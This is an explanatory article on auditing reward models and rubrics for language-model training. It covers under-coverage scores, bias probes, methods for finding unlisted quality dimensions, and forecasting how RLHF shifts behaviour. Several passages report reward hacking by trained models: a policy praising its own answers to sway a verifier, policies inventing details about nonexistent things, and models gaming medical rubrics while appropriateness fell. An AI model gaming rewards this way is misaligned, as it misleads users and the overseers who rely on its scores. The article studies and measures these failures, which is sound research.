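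Nadaf tried this on ArmoRM and on another open reward model, Skywork-Reward. On Skywork, moving along any of six directions raised the reward. The slope was 0.77 for confidence and 0.71 for hedging, although the two are nearly opposites. The six directions may share a broader feature that Skywork rewards, in which case none of them isolates the quality it is named after.

The slopes also add little evidence beyond what the gradient already implies. For all six directions on Skywork, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between *v* and *w*. The formula for *r* guarantees roughly this result if the auditor adds *v* at the last layer, which is the library's default.

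Another part of the library is for finding which parts of a reward model produce the reward. Each layer adds something to *h*, so the final reward splits exactly into a sum of contributions from the parts of the model. *Attribution* calculates these contributions. *Activation patching* tests more directly what each part does. It replaces one part's activity on a preferred answer with its activity on a rejected answer, runs the rest of the model again and measures the change in reward.

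Attribution was a poor guide to causes in Nadaf's comparison of 64 parts of each model, because the parts with the largest contributions did not tend to have the largest effects in patching. The mean rank correlation between the two was −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. In one Skywork example, the last layer made the largest contribution, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching had its largest effect in the first layer, probably because everything later depends on it.

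These averages are imprecise, since each comes from only three pairs of answers. Patching is also an imperfect standard, because it can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that the parts that contribute most to the reward matter most. Edited pairs avoid this problem because they compare the rewards for whole answers.

### The under-coverage score

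*reward-lens* also offers a single number for how poorly an evaluation covers each quality. The library calls it a distortion index, but *under-coverage score* is a clearer name. An auditor writes a set of *probes*, each a pair of answers, and tags each probe with the qualities it tests. The calculation then has three stages:

$$c_i=\frac{\Delta r_i-\Delta r_{\min}}{\Delta r_{\max}-\Delta r_{\min}},\qquad C_d=1-\prod_{i\ \text{tests}\ d}(1-c_i),\qquad S_d=1-\frac{C_d}{\max_k C_k}$$

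The *discrimination* *c* of a probe is Δ*r*, the difference in reward between its two answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The *effective coverage* *C* of a quality combines the *c* values of all the probes that test it. If *c* were the chance that a probe catches a fault, and the probes were independent, *C* would be the chance that at least one catches it. The under-coverage score *S* compares a quality's *C* with that of the best-covered quality, and runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

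Suppose the medical assistant's auditor has two probes for accuracy, one for tone and none for candour:

| Quality | Discrimination of its probes | Effective coverage | Under-coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 and 0.5 | 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90 | 1 − 0.90/0.90 = 0 |
| Tone | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 − 0.60/0.90 = 0.33 |
| Candour | None | 0 | 1 − 0/0.90 = 1 |

The ranking looks sensible, but the best-covered quality always scores 0, however poor its coverage. If effective coverage were ten times lower for every quality (0.09, 0.06 and 0), the scores would be the same. We can therefore use the score to rank the gaps within one evaluation, but not to judge whether the evaluation is good.

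The score also depends heavily on the auditor's choices, which can change it even when the reward model stays the same. Candour scores 1 here because nobody wrote a probe for it, and it would score 1 even if the reward model responded strongly to candour. If the auditor tagged the stronger accuracy probe as also testing candour, candour's score would drop to 0.11. If the auditor replaced the single tone probe with five weak ones of 0.3 each, tone's effective coverage would rise to 0.83 and its score would fall from 0.33 to 0.08.

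Nadaf's paper also doesn't specify which set of probes supplies the smallest and largest differences in reward used for rescaling. Suppose the three probes above raised the reward by 4, 2.5 and 3 points. On a fixed scale from 0 to 5, their discriminations are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, as in the table. If the scale instead runs from the smallest to the largest of these three increases, the discriminations become 1, 0 and 0.33, and tone's score doubles to 0.67. The weakest probe always gets a discrimination of 0 on this second scale, even if the reward responded to it substantially.

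The same rescaling hides penalties. If the reward falls when an answer becomes more candid, and no other probe gives a worse result, the candour probe gets a discrimination of 0. Candour then scores 1, the same score it would get if the reward did not depend on it or if the auditor had forgotten to test it. But a penalty is much more dangerous than either, because training would push the assistant to be less candid.

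Nadaf presents the score as a practical version of Wang and Huang's theory, but the two measures run in opposite directions. Unlike the weight ratio, which divides by what each quality is worth, the under-coverage score doesn't account for importance. It also can't flag a quality that earns too much reward. If the reward responds more to length than to anything else, length will appear as the best-covered dimension, with a score of 0.

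### Bias probes on two reward models

The paper doesn't report under-coverage scores for Skywork or ArmoRM, but it does report separate *bias probes*, which test whether a reward model favours an answer for a bad reason. Each probe compares a neutral answer with a biased one, such as the same content in a more authoritative tone. Each result is an effect size, which is the average difference in reward divided by its standard deviation. A positive number means the model gave the biased version a higher reward on average.

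| Bias | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| More confident tone | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| More formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Flattering agreement with a false claim | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

Nadaf also tested repetition, but with only one pair there is no variation to divide by, so the effect size came out as infinite.

Taken at face value, the table would be useful to the medical company. ArmoRM rewarded a confident tone over a hedged one, so training against it might make the assistant less candid. Skywork rewarded the hedged tone over the confident one, although the earlier gradient suggested that it rewarded confidence. The pairs are probably the better guide, because they compare the actual rewards for complete answers.

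But there are far too few pairs. With two pairs, an effect size depends mostly on how closely the pairs happen to agree. Differences of 1.0 and 1.1 give an effect size of about 15, while differences of 1.0 and 2.0 give only about 2, even though the average difference is larger. Nadaf acknowledges the problem and recommends at least 30 pairs for each bias.

The table is no reason to think reward models in general have overcome these biases either. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) systematically measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular models and towards answers in certain positions.

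### Testing whether an audit predicts anything

Nadaf proposes an experiment to test whether the under-coverage score can forecast damage. Researchers would train a reward model with one quality deliberately missing from its evaluation, then calculate the score for every quality. They would then train a language model against that reward model and check whether the quality with the worst score was the one that deteriorated. Nadaf calls this the boldest test the library allows, but had not run it.

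If the auditor knew which quality was missing, success in the experiment would mean little, because leaving out the probes for that quality guarantees it a score of 1. Someone who doesn't know which quality is missing should therefore write the probes, making them equally good for every quality. The researchers would also need a comparison run with the missing quality restored. With four qualities, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. If the researchers ran the experiment four times, leaving out a different quality each time, the chance of guessing all four would be 1 in 256.

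They would also need a separate measure of each quality, and a general-purpose language model may not be the best choice. Gehrmann asked several such models to judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, and all did worse than an older model trained specifically for that task.

A brief search found no published run of Nadaf's experiment, but two papers come close. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes planting known biases in an AI judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and then training a small language model against it. In the runs that led to reward hacking, the biased judge's score kept rising while an unbiased judge's score fell or levelled off. This split began at widely different points in different runs, so knowing the bias was not enough to predict when it would matter.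 Some affected models also lost little on a general chat benchmark, which is another reason to measure the specific quality at risk.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is closer to a forecast, because it used edits to measure the incentive in the reward without any training. The researchers also trained models against the same kind of reward. In medicine, the score for meeting the rubric's criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness, which they measured with separate criteria written by doctors, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The edits would lead one to expect this, since naming extra items raised the reward a lot and omitting the key recommendation barely lowered it. However, the forecast wasn't blind, because the researchers designed the edits to imitate what trained models do and so already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

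They repeated the analysis in three other subjects, which makes it possible to check whether the incentives predict where the damage is worst:

| Subject | Reward for adding correct but unrequested material (points) | Reward for merely naming an item, as a share of that | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 22.7 | 32% | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | 17.9 | 13% | −7.1 |
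| Writing | 18.9 | 7% | +16.0 |
| Science | 10.8 | −8% | −11.2 |

(The medical figure differs slightly from the one above because this comparison used a different set of prompts.)

Both measures correctly rank medicine as the subject most at risk, but they also rank science as the safest, and it had the second-largest fall. The researchers' explanation is that models trained on science rubrics had to add real material, which still made their answers more redundant. Rubrics for writing rewarded added material even more, yet the writing improved, and the researchers do not settle why.

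## Finding dimensions that nobody listed

If the doctors auditing the medical assistant had not thought of candour, their results would have had three rows and no sign of a serious gap. Repairs can also miss problems that nobody listed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes how to correct five known biases in reward models, including preferences for length and bold text, but it is unclear how well this would work on other biases.

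Researchers have looked for missing dimensions by comparing answers and asking how they differ. The comparison can use a rubric, a model in training, a set of human preferences or a reward model, and the choice affects which dimensions they can find.

### Marking answers with and without the rubric

Judges can mark the same answers twice, once against the rubric and once for overall quality. In the ibuprofen example, answer A gets the higher score from the company, but a judge without the rubric might prefer B because it is open about what information is missing. An auditor who reads enough of these reversals has a good chance of noticing that the rubric leaves out candour.

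A reversal can also happen because a weak verifier misapplied a good rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate this cause from flaws in the rubric. They first have the training verifier and three stronger models from different families grade the same answers with the same rubric, so any disagreement comes from the verifiers. They then compare strong judges that have the rubric with strong judges that don't. This comparison involves no weak verifier, so the rubric is the likely cause of any disagreement.

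In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while the judges without it preferred the original. This disagreement showed that the rubrics left something out, but not what it was. To narrow it down, they checked which qualities, such as conciseness and factual correctness, had changed along with the disagreement. That step again requires a list of qualities, but if nothing on the list explains the disagreement, the auditor at least knows to keep looking.

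Judges without a rubric have their own biases, such as a preference for long answers, and these will cause some of the reversals. The comparison also won't reveal a quality that neither group of judges notices.

### Refining a rubric on strong answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, look for missing criteria before training, by comparing answers that already score well. Their reason is that errors in a reward matter most among high-scoring answers. They assume that the untrained model's true and proxy scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty of β, the trained model's expected true reward is then a weighted average of true scores:

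$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)\propto e^{u/\beta}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true score of an answer whose proxy score is *u*, and the weights *w*(*u*) add up to 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to high proxy scores. If β is 0.1 (a KL divergence of about 1.3 nats), the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the weight.

In this model, two answers with the same true score always get the same proxy score. A rubric with a missing dimension breaks that assumption, so the formula is more useful as a reason to check high-scoring answers than as a prediction of how much harm the omission will do.

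The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt alone.
2. Other, stronger models write candidate answers.
3. A verifier scores the candidates and picks the top two.
4. GPT-4.1 looks for differences between those two and adds or refines criteria to capture them.
5. The process repeats with the new rubric.

Two answers to a prompt about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer met it.

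Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on medical prompts. With the initial rubrics, it beat a stronger version of the same model in 21.7% of comparisons. With rubrics refined on four pairs of strong and varied answers, it won 34.4%. Refining the rubrics on a single pair from a weaker model raised the win rate only slightly, to 22.4%.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so any quality it overlooks would be missing from both. The results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics curated by experts, are therefore better evidence, and the score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351. With longer training, models trained on the refined rubrics eventually got worse too, but much later than those trained on the initial rubrics.

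Even the refined rubrics were poor at separating strong answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3% before refinement (ties counted as errors).

### Drawing criteria from a model in training

A policy may develop faults that don't appear in other models' answers. For example, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier case of a model that learned during training to praise its own answers, in lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". The praise often misled the verifier into agreeing. People are unlikely to write a criterion against such self-praise before they have seen it.

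Their method, OnlineRubrics, therefore updates the rubric during training. At each step, the current policy and a comparison policy answer the same prompt. The comparison policy is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. Another language model compares eight pairs of these answers and writes weighted criteria for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, basing each criterion on something in one of the answers. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are removed, a large addition to human-written rubrics that averaged 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert ones.

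Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of added criteria and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general instructions, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers:

| Criteria added to the human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 36.2% |
| The same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4% | 36.6% |
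| Criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 33.6% |
| Criteria drawn from pairs (original model) | 54.0% | 37.6% |
| Criteria drawn from pairs (previous step) | 55.0% | 38.1% |

Comparing pairs clearly worked better than reading answers one at a time. But part of the gain on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers, because the length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.4 to 3.5 points. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is also small. These scores measure the effect of the added criteria as a group, so they don't confirm that any particular criterion describes a real gap.

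Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in a training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a correct criterion lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, and a language model can easily add one that doesn't.

Their own example shows how this could happen. A prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only that the answer mention limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and they treat this as a merit the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that addition would reward a false claim.

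Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn more generally that updating the rubric and the policy together risks feedback loops, drifting criteria, and dependence on the evaluator. At least in medicine, an expert should probably check new criteria before they affect training, although this would be slow if the criteria change at every step.

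### Whether faults are harder to list than merits

Rezaei and colleagues observe that rubrics tend to describe what a good answer contains and emphasise faults less. This is plausible, because a prompt suggests what a good answer should include but few of the many ways it could go wrong. In the limewater example, another answer adds an accurate but irrelevant detail about solubility and still gets full marks. The medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had a similar gap, since no criterion forbade an unnecessary high-risk test.

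However, rubric writers evidently miss many merits as well as faults, since most of what these methods add is not about faults. When Rezaei and colleagues grouped the new criteria by theme, the most common theme was transparent, reproducible reasoning. Criteria against gaming made up 7.7%, and those about uncertainty and error handling 5.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that 6.6% of refinements to medical rubrics were penalties or prohibitions, while 16.7% were demands for explicit statements or justifications.

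We can't settle the question from these percentages, because the instructions influenced them. OnlineRubrics allows only positive weights, so a fault has to appear as a merit, such as "avoids over-enumeration". Its instructions also tell the language model to look for reward hacking and for answers that switch languages, so the model didn't find those faults entirely unprompted. In *Chasing the Tail*, the instructions for the initial rubrics require that "yes" always means the answer is good.

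Experts can list faults that they expect. A human-written rubric for a question about making a chemical from glyoxal had 20 criteria, six of which were penalties, mostly for specific mistakes in chemistry. OnlineRubrics added criteria for concision and keeping to one language. So listing faults may be less difficult than anticipating the ones that human experts rarely commit. In a fair test, experts would write rubrics before training, and researchers would then count how many of the merits and faults that later proved important were missing from them.

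### Searching preference data

A dimension can go missing even earlier, when people choose between the answers that will train a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the ways its paired answers differ, from its *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict people's choices. If both answers in every pair are equally candid, the choices can't show whether people value candour.

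Their method learns features from pairs of answers instead of starting with a list. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. It trains a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences, which is a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features from a larger set, here about 4 out of 32. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and names the feature. Another model checks the name on 300 other pairs, and the method discards names that don't match the feature well enough. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

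Some of the results are relevant to the medical assistant. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Movva and colleagues describe as widely used, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer was 8 points more likely to win. A reward model trained on such data might penalise candour. But the HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with evasion, so people may have disliked only the evasion.

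The method can also find qualities that have little effect on which answers people prefer. In another dataset, answers often differed in whether they said that the right decision depended on the user's circumstances, but this changed the win rate by only 1 point. A reward model trained on those preferences would probably learn to give such answers little extra reward.

Together, Movva and colleagues' features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In 60.4% of cases, an annotator's written reason for a choice matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Across five datasets, 47 features predicted people's choices. Three outside researchers judged all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful.

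The 47 "helpful" features aren't necessarily new, however. One may well be the preference for headings, lists and bold text, which researchers already knew about. The features are also correlated with people's choices and may not explain them, although a reward model can still learn those correlations. Because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, the method is unlikely to find a gap in accuracy.

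*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tried to derive readable principles from preference data. Such principles are a useful starting point, but a developer still has to check whether the finished reward model follows them.

### Searching a reward model

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward model directly. A language model, the *explainer*, receives two answers, along with which one the reward model prefers, and suggests specific behaviours that might explain the preference. Another model then adds each behaviour to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one, changing as little else as possible. A suggestion passes only if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. He, Wu and colleagues then train the explainer to favour the kinds of suggestion that passed.

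On one reward model, 21.1% of the explanations from an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes passed both tests. GPT-4o, without special training, reached 35.6%, and the best trained explainer reached 48.4%. Across three reward models, the trained explainers had pass rates between 38% and 48%. More than half of their explanations still failed, so a developer should test each one before acting on it.

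A suggestion that passes both tests doesn't necessarily reveal a fault, since a good reward model should reward many behaviours. Someone has to decide which of the confirmed behaviours have nothing to do with quality. These behaviours aren't necessarily new either, because the explainer's training data included examples of known reward hacking.

A more basic limitation is that the method looks for behaviours that raise the reward, so it is unlikely to reveal a quality that has no effect on the reward. It could show that the medical company's reward model gives higher scores for a confident tone, but probably not that it gives no credit for candour. An auditor who saw the first problem might suspect the second, but would have to test for it separately.

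### What can be found before training

All of these methods need answers that differ in the missing quality. Some can get them before training, while others rely on the policy itself to produce them:

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | Before optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks with and without a rubric | Answers and two kinds of judge | Signs that the rubric omits something | Yes, but training may expose more |
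| Refining on strong answers | An initial rubric and other models' answers | Criteria that separate good answers | Yes |
| Drawing criteria during training | A rubric and a policy in training | Criteria for behaviour as it emerges | No |
| Searching preference data | Pairs of answers and people's choices | Differences that people reward, penalise or ignore | Yes |
| Searching a reward model | A finished reward model and pairs of answers | Behaviours that raise the reward | Yes |

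The search of preference data can begin before anyone has chosen between the answers, because measurable preferences depend only on the answers. A team can therefore check cheaply whether a dataset varies in candour before paying people to label it.

A search before training is least likely to find behaviours like self-praise, which may be too rare to notice until the reward has made them common. To find them, developers will have to optimise the model a little and then look again.

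### Who decides how many dimensions there are

There is arguably no fixed set of dimensions to find, because the analyst can treat candour as one quality or as several, such as admitting ignorance, stating assumptions and pointing out weak evidence. Wang and Huang accept this and compare it to economics, where the modeller decides what counts as a separate good. They argue that their results hold as long as quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, whatever the exact number.

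That reasonably defends the claim that a gap exists, but it doesn't help much with ranking gaps. In their theory, every unmeasured dimension has the same weight ratio. If the medical evaluation ignores candour, conciseness and cost to the patient, the company can't use the ratio to decide which one to fix first.

The company could break the tie by how much each quality is worth, but the result depends on how the analyst divides the qualities. If candour is worth 4 points and conciseness 2, candour comes first. If the analyst splits candour into four qualities worth 1 point each, conciseness comes first, even though the answers and the company's wishes haven't changed.

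Combining dimensions can also hide a gap. In the doctors' audit, the ratio was 1.00 for tone and 0.05 for candour. If the auditor had combined them as "communication", the ratio would have been (2.0 + 0.2)/(2 + 4), or 0.37. That is still the lowest in the table, but much less alarming than 0.05. The company might respond by rewarding communication more, and the assistant could earn the extra points by improving its tone.

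Movva and colleagues settled on 32 features because larger sets were more repetitive and predicted people's choices hardly any better. This gives an analyst a reason to stop dividing features further, but it depends on what influences the people who choose between answers, which may not be what the company values.

Ranking specific changes to answers may be safer than ranking named dimensions. For example, the company can remove an answer's sentence about the missing type of blood-pressure tablet, then estimate how much value the answer loses and how much its score falls. Neither number depends on whether anyone classes that sentence as candour, completeness or communication.

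## Forecasting changes from samples taken before training

Comparing how much a change is worth with how much it moves the score shows where an evaluation is weak, but predicting what training will do also requires knowing how the model's answers already vary. For example, if the more candid answers tend to score well for some other reason, training may make the model more candid even though the evaluation doesn't reward candour itself.

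In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to forecast how a policy will respond when developers change its reward model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model fitted to people's choices.) The forecast needs only a sample of the current policy's answers, with scores from the old and new reward models.

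### The covariance rule

Let *f* be any countable feature of an answer, such as its length, and let Δ*r* be the new reward minus the old one. Suppose that training on the new reward instead of the old one multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\kappa\Delta r}$, where κ (kappa) is how strongly training has acted. The average of *f* becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,e^{\kappa\Delta r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\kappa\Delta r}]}$$

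When κΔ*r* is small, $e^{\kappa\Delta r}$ is close to 1 + κΔ*r*, and the change in the average works out as

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\;\approx\;\kappa\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f\,\Delta r]-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta r]\big)\;=\;\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\Delta r)$$

A feature should become more common if the answers with more of it gained reward relative to the others, and less common if they lost reward.

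The covariance must be calculated among answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. This is the *within-prompt covariance*. Suppose a new reward model adds a point to every answer about programming, and such answers are usually long. Length and reward will then be correlated across prompts, but writing a longer answer to any given prompt won't increase its reward.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives each of four answers to a medical question equally often, and its developers have replaced the reward model for an unrelated reason, such as rewarding clearer headings.

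| Answer | Words | Checked facts | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 2 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Average | 250 | 2 | +0.05 |

We get the covariance with length by multiplying each answer's difference from the average length by its difference from the average reward change, then averaging the products, which gives (37.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 37.5)/4 = +20. The same calculation for checked facts gives (−0.25 + 0 + 0 − 0.25)/4 = −0.125. Length should therefore rise and checking should fall, although neither is part of the new reward.

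With κ = 1, the forecast is 270 words and 1.875 checked facts, and reweighting the four answers exactly gives 269.9 and 1.876. With κ = 10, the forecast is 450 words, longer than any of the four answers, while exact reweighting gives 379. The forecast direction is still right, but the forecast change is too large because the rule assumes a small change.

An audit based on edited pairs could miss this. Deleting a checked fact might not change the reward, so the auditor would learn only that the evaluation ignores checking. But training changes the probability of whole answers, including everything in them, and here the answers that gained reward happen to be poorly checked.

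### Two readings of kappa

There are two reasons to expect a factor of the form $e^{\kappa\Delta r}$, and they give κ different values.

If training with a KL penalty of weight β reaches its optimum, the policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Changing an answer's reward by $\Delta r$ therefore multiplies its probability under the optimal policy by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, again up to rescaling, so κ, the coefficient of $\Delta r$ in the exponent, is 1/β.

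The other concerns the start of training. Each step multiplies an answer's probability by roughly $e^{\eta(r-\bar r)}$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward for that prompt and η is the step size. After *t* steps, an answer's probability differs by a factor of about $e^{\eta t\Delta r}$ between two runs that began with the same policy but used different rewards. κ is therefore about η*t* at this stage, and it doesn't depend on β because the KL penalty affects both runs equally at first.

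Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared these readings by raising the reward for formatting and training for 400 steps at three values of β. Formatting initially changed about equally fast at all three, as the early reading implies. At equilibrium, cutting β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should quadruple the change, but the change only grew from 3.9 to 7.4 extra formatting elements per answer. They conjecture that the training process has a hidden pull towards the starting policy, equivalent to adding about 0.0065 to β. A later test put this figure at 0.0029 after the reward for formatting increased and at zero after it decreased, so the explanation is incomplete.

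Developers can forecast the direction of a change without knowing κ, but to forecast its size they need to have observed the effect of at least one earlier edit to the same system.

### An experiment with forecasts fixed in advance

To test the rule, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They started from six versions of it, each already trained for 600 steps against the same type of reward model.

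They then changed how strongly individual features affected that reward model's scores. To measure a feature's effect on reward, they used a program to delete it from answers without changing the rest of the text, and took the average drop in reward. They retrained the reward model on pairs of original and edited answers, with the labels shifted to raise or lower this effect by a chosen amount. They also trained a *placebo* reward model in the same way but with unshifted labels, so the features' effects on its reward should have stayed the same.

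They varied the reward for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. Two reward levels per feature make 16 combinations, of which they used a balanced half (a *fractional factorial design*). They trained each of the six starting policies in nine runs of 200 steps, eight with altered reward models and one with the placebo, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy and recorded their forecasts.

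The rival forecast multiplies the change in the reward for each feature by the covariances between features. It assumes that the change in total reward is the sum of these per-feature changes. For example, if the reward for headers rises and answers with more headers tend to be longer, it predicts longer answers.

A forecast direction counted as stable if it was the same for all six starting policies. In the main analysis of six altered reward models, 20 of the 24 directions were stable, and all 20 were correct by steps 160 to 200. This result is less impressive because the rival also got all 20 right. In addition, the average change for headers and list markers always went in the same direction as the designed change in their reward, so anyone who knew the design could have guessed it.

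The sizes are a harder test. The researchers measured how much of the squared change in each feature the forecasts explained, on a scale where predicting no change scores zero:

| Feature | Covariance rule | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

They fitted one κ per feature to the results, so these percentages measure how well each forecast captured the pattern of changes across runs, but not whether it could have predicted the absolute sizes of those changes beforehand. Using one κ for all three features leaves the covariance rule at 82%.

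### Why length made the difference

No program can delete an answer's length and keep the rest, so the reward for length can't be measured separately. The forecast based on measured rewards can predict length only through the features that were measured. When the researchers lowered the reward for all the formatting and for summaries, this forecast predicted shorter answers. The answers instead grew by 1.28 standard deviations, while the covariance rule had predicted a rise of 0.62.

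The retraining had evidently changed how the reward model scored longer answers, not just formatted ones. The covariance rule includes such side effects, even unidentified ones, because they are part of Δ*r*. The researchers measured one side effect, a change in the reward for an ordinary sentence. Accounting for it raised the price forecast's share from 50% to 73% and left the covariance rule's at 82%.

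The effects of separate edits on the reward also don't always add up to their combined effect. On average, deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum. An auditor who edits one quality at a time could likewise underestimate the loss of several qualities together.

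The price forecast did better than the covariance rule in an unplanned analysis that left out length and used one κ for the four priced features. It explained 69%, compared with 38% for the covariance rule. Most of the difference came from resource lists, which were so rare that they responded much less than the other features. With a separate κ for each feature, the covariance rule again did slightly better, explaining 81% compared with 75%.

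### Excluded runs, another algorithm and real upgrades

The main results leave out two of the eight altered reward models. Both raised the reward for summaries and lowered the reward for headers, and training against them made answers so long that 48% and 30% reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. The analysis plan already excluded any case above 10%. Including both would have left the covariance rule at 83% and reduced the reward-based forecast to 15%, so the exclusion didn't improve the rule's result. But developers can't exclude failures in their own training runs, and two in eight is a high failure rate.

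The rule also worked with GRPO, a training algorithm that divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards for its prompt. After the researchers adjusted the rule for that division, it got the direction right in all 22 stable forecasts and explained 75% of the change, while prices explained 55%.

A more practical test replaced the reward model, which had been trained on 3,000 pairs of answers. Two of the replacements were from the same model family and were trained on 20,000 and 80,000 pairs. The third was from another family and was trained on 20,000. With the κ values from the earlier runs, the covariance rule explained 66% of the change and predicted all seven stable directions correctly. This is the best evidence that the rule can forecast the size of changes, because nothing was fitted to the new results. However, one forecast was far too low. With the reward model from the other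 family, the policy added about three and a half times as many headers as predicted.

Forecasting also takes much less compute than training. In the paper, all the sampling, scoring and reward-model training used fewer than 100 GPU-hours, while the training runs used about 2,950.

### Measuring rent

Developers usually care more about whether the answers got better than about how many headers they contain. To assess this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a measure called *rent*, from an earlier paper with the same first author. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines rent as the proxy reward minus a gold reward, with both on a standard scale. The paper borrows the term from economics, where it means income that a firm obtains by influencing rules rather than by producing anything of value. The gold reward is the average score of two larger reward models, so,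 as in the earlier overoptimisation experiments, it misses any quality those models don't measure.

They trained one Qwen policy and one Llama policy against a reward model from each family. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was rent. Overall quality mostly levelled off rather than declining, and the gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

Some qualities did get much worse. The researchers asked each policy factual questions and questions about things that do not exist, such as the provisions of a "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014".

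| Policy | Training reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores for confident detail, and the policies learned to invent it. The Llama model rewarded responses that seemed diligent, so the policies learned to explain how the user could look up the answer. As a result, the Llama policy gave almost no correct answers. It invented fewer details but was hardly more candid.

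Flattery, in contrast, stayed about the same. Both reward models gave similar scores to answers that accepted a user's wrong suggestion and answers that didn't, although the gold reward was clearly lower for those that accepted it. The reward models missed this difference, but accepting a wrong suggestion earned little extra reward during training. The covariance rule would also predict little change in flattery if accepting a wrong suggestion has almost no covariance with the reward.

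Rewards measured before training would not have predicted every change in the table. The Llama reward model initially scored the Llama policy's invented details 0.56 standard deviations higher than its honest admissions of uncertainty, but training greatly reduced the inventions. This comparison was between answers to different questions, so it didn't test the covariance rule. It also relied on very few honest answers, because the policy invented details 95% of the time.

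### A forecast of rent that reversed

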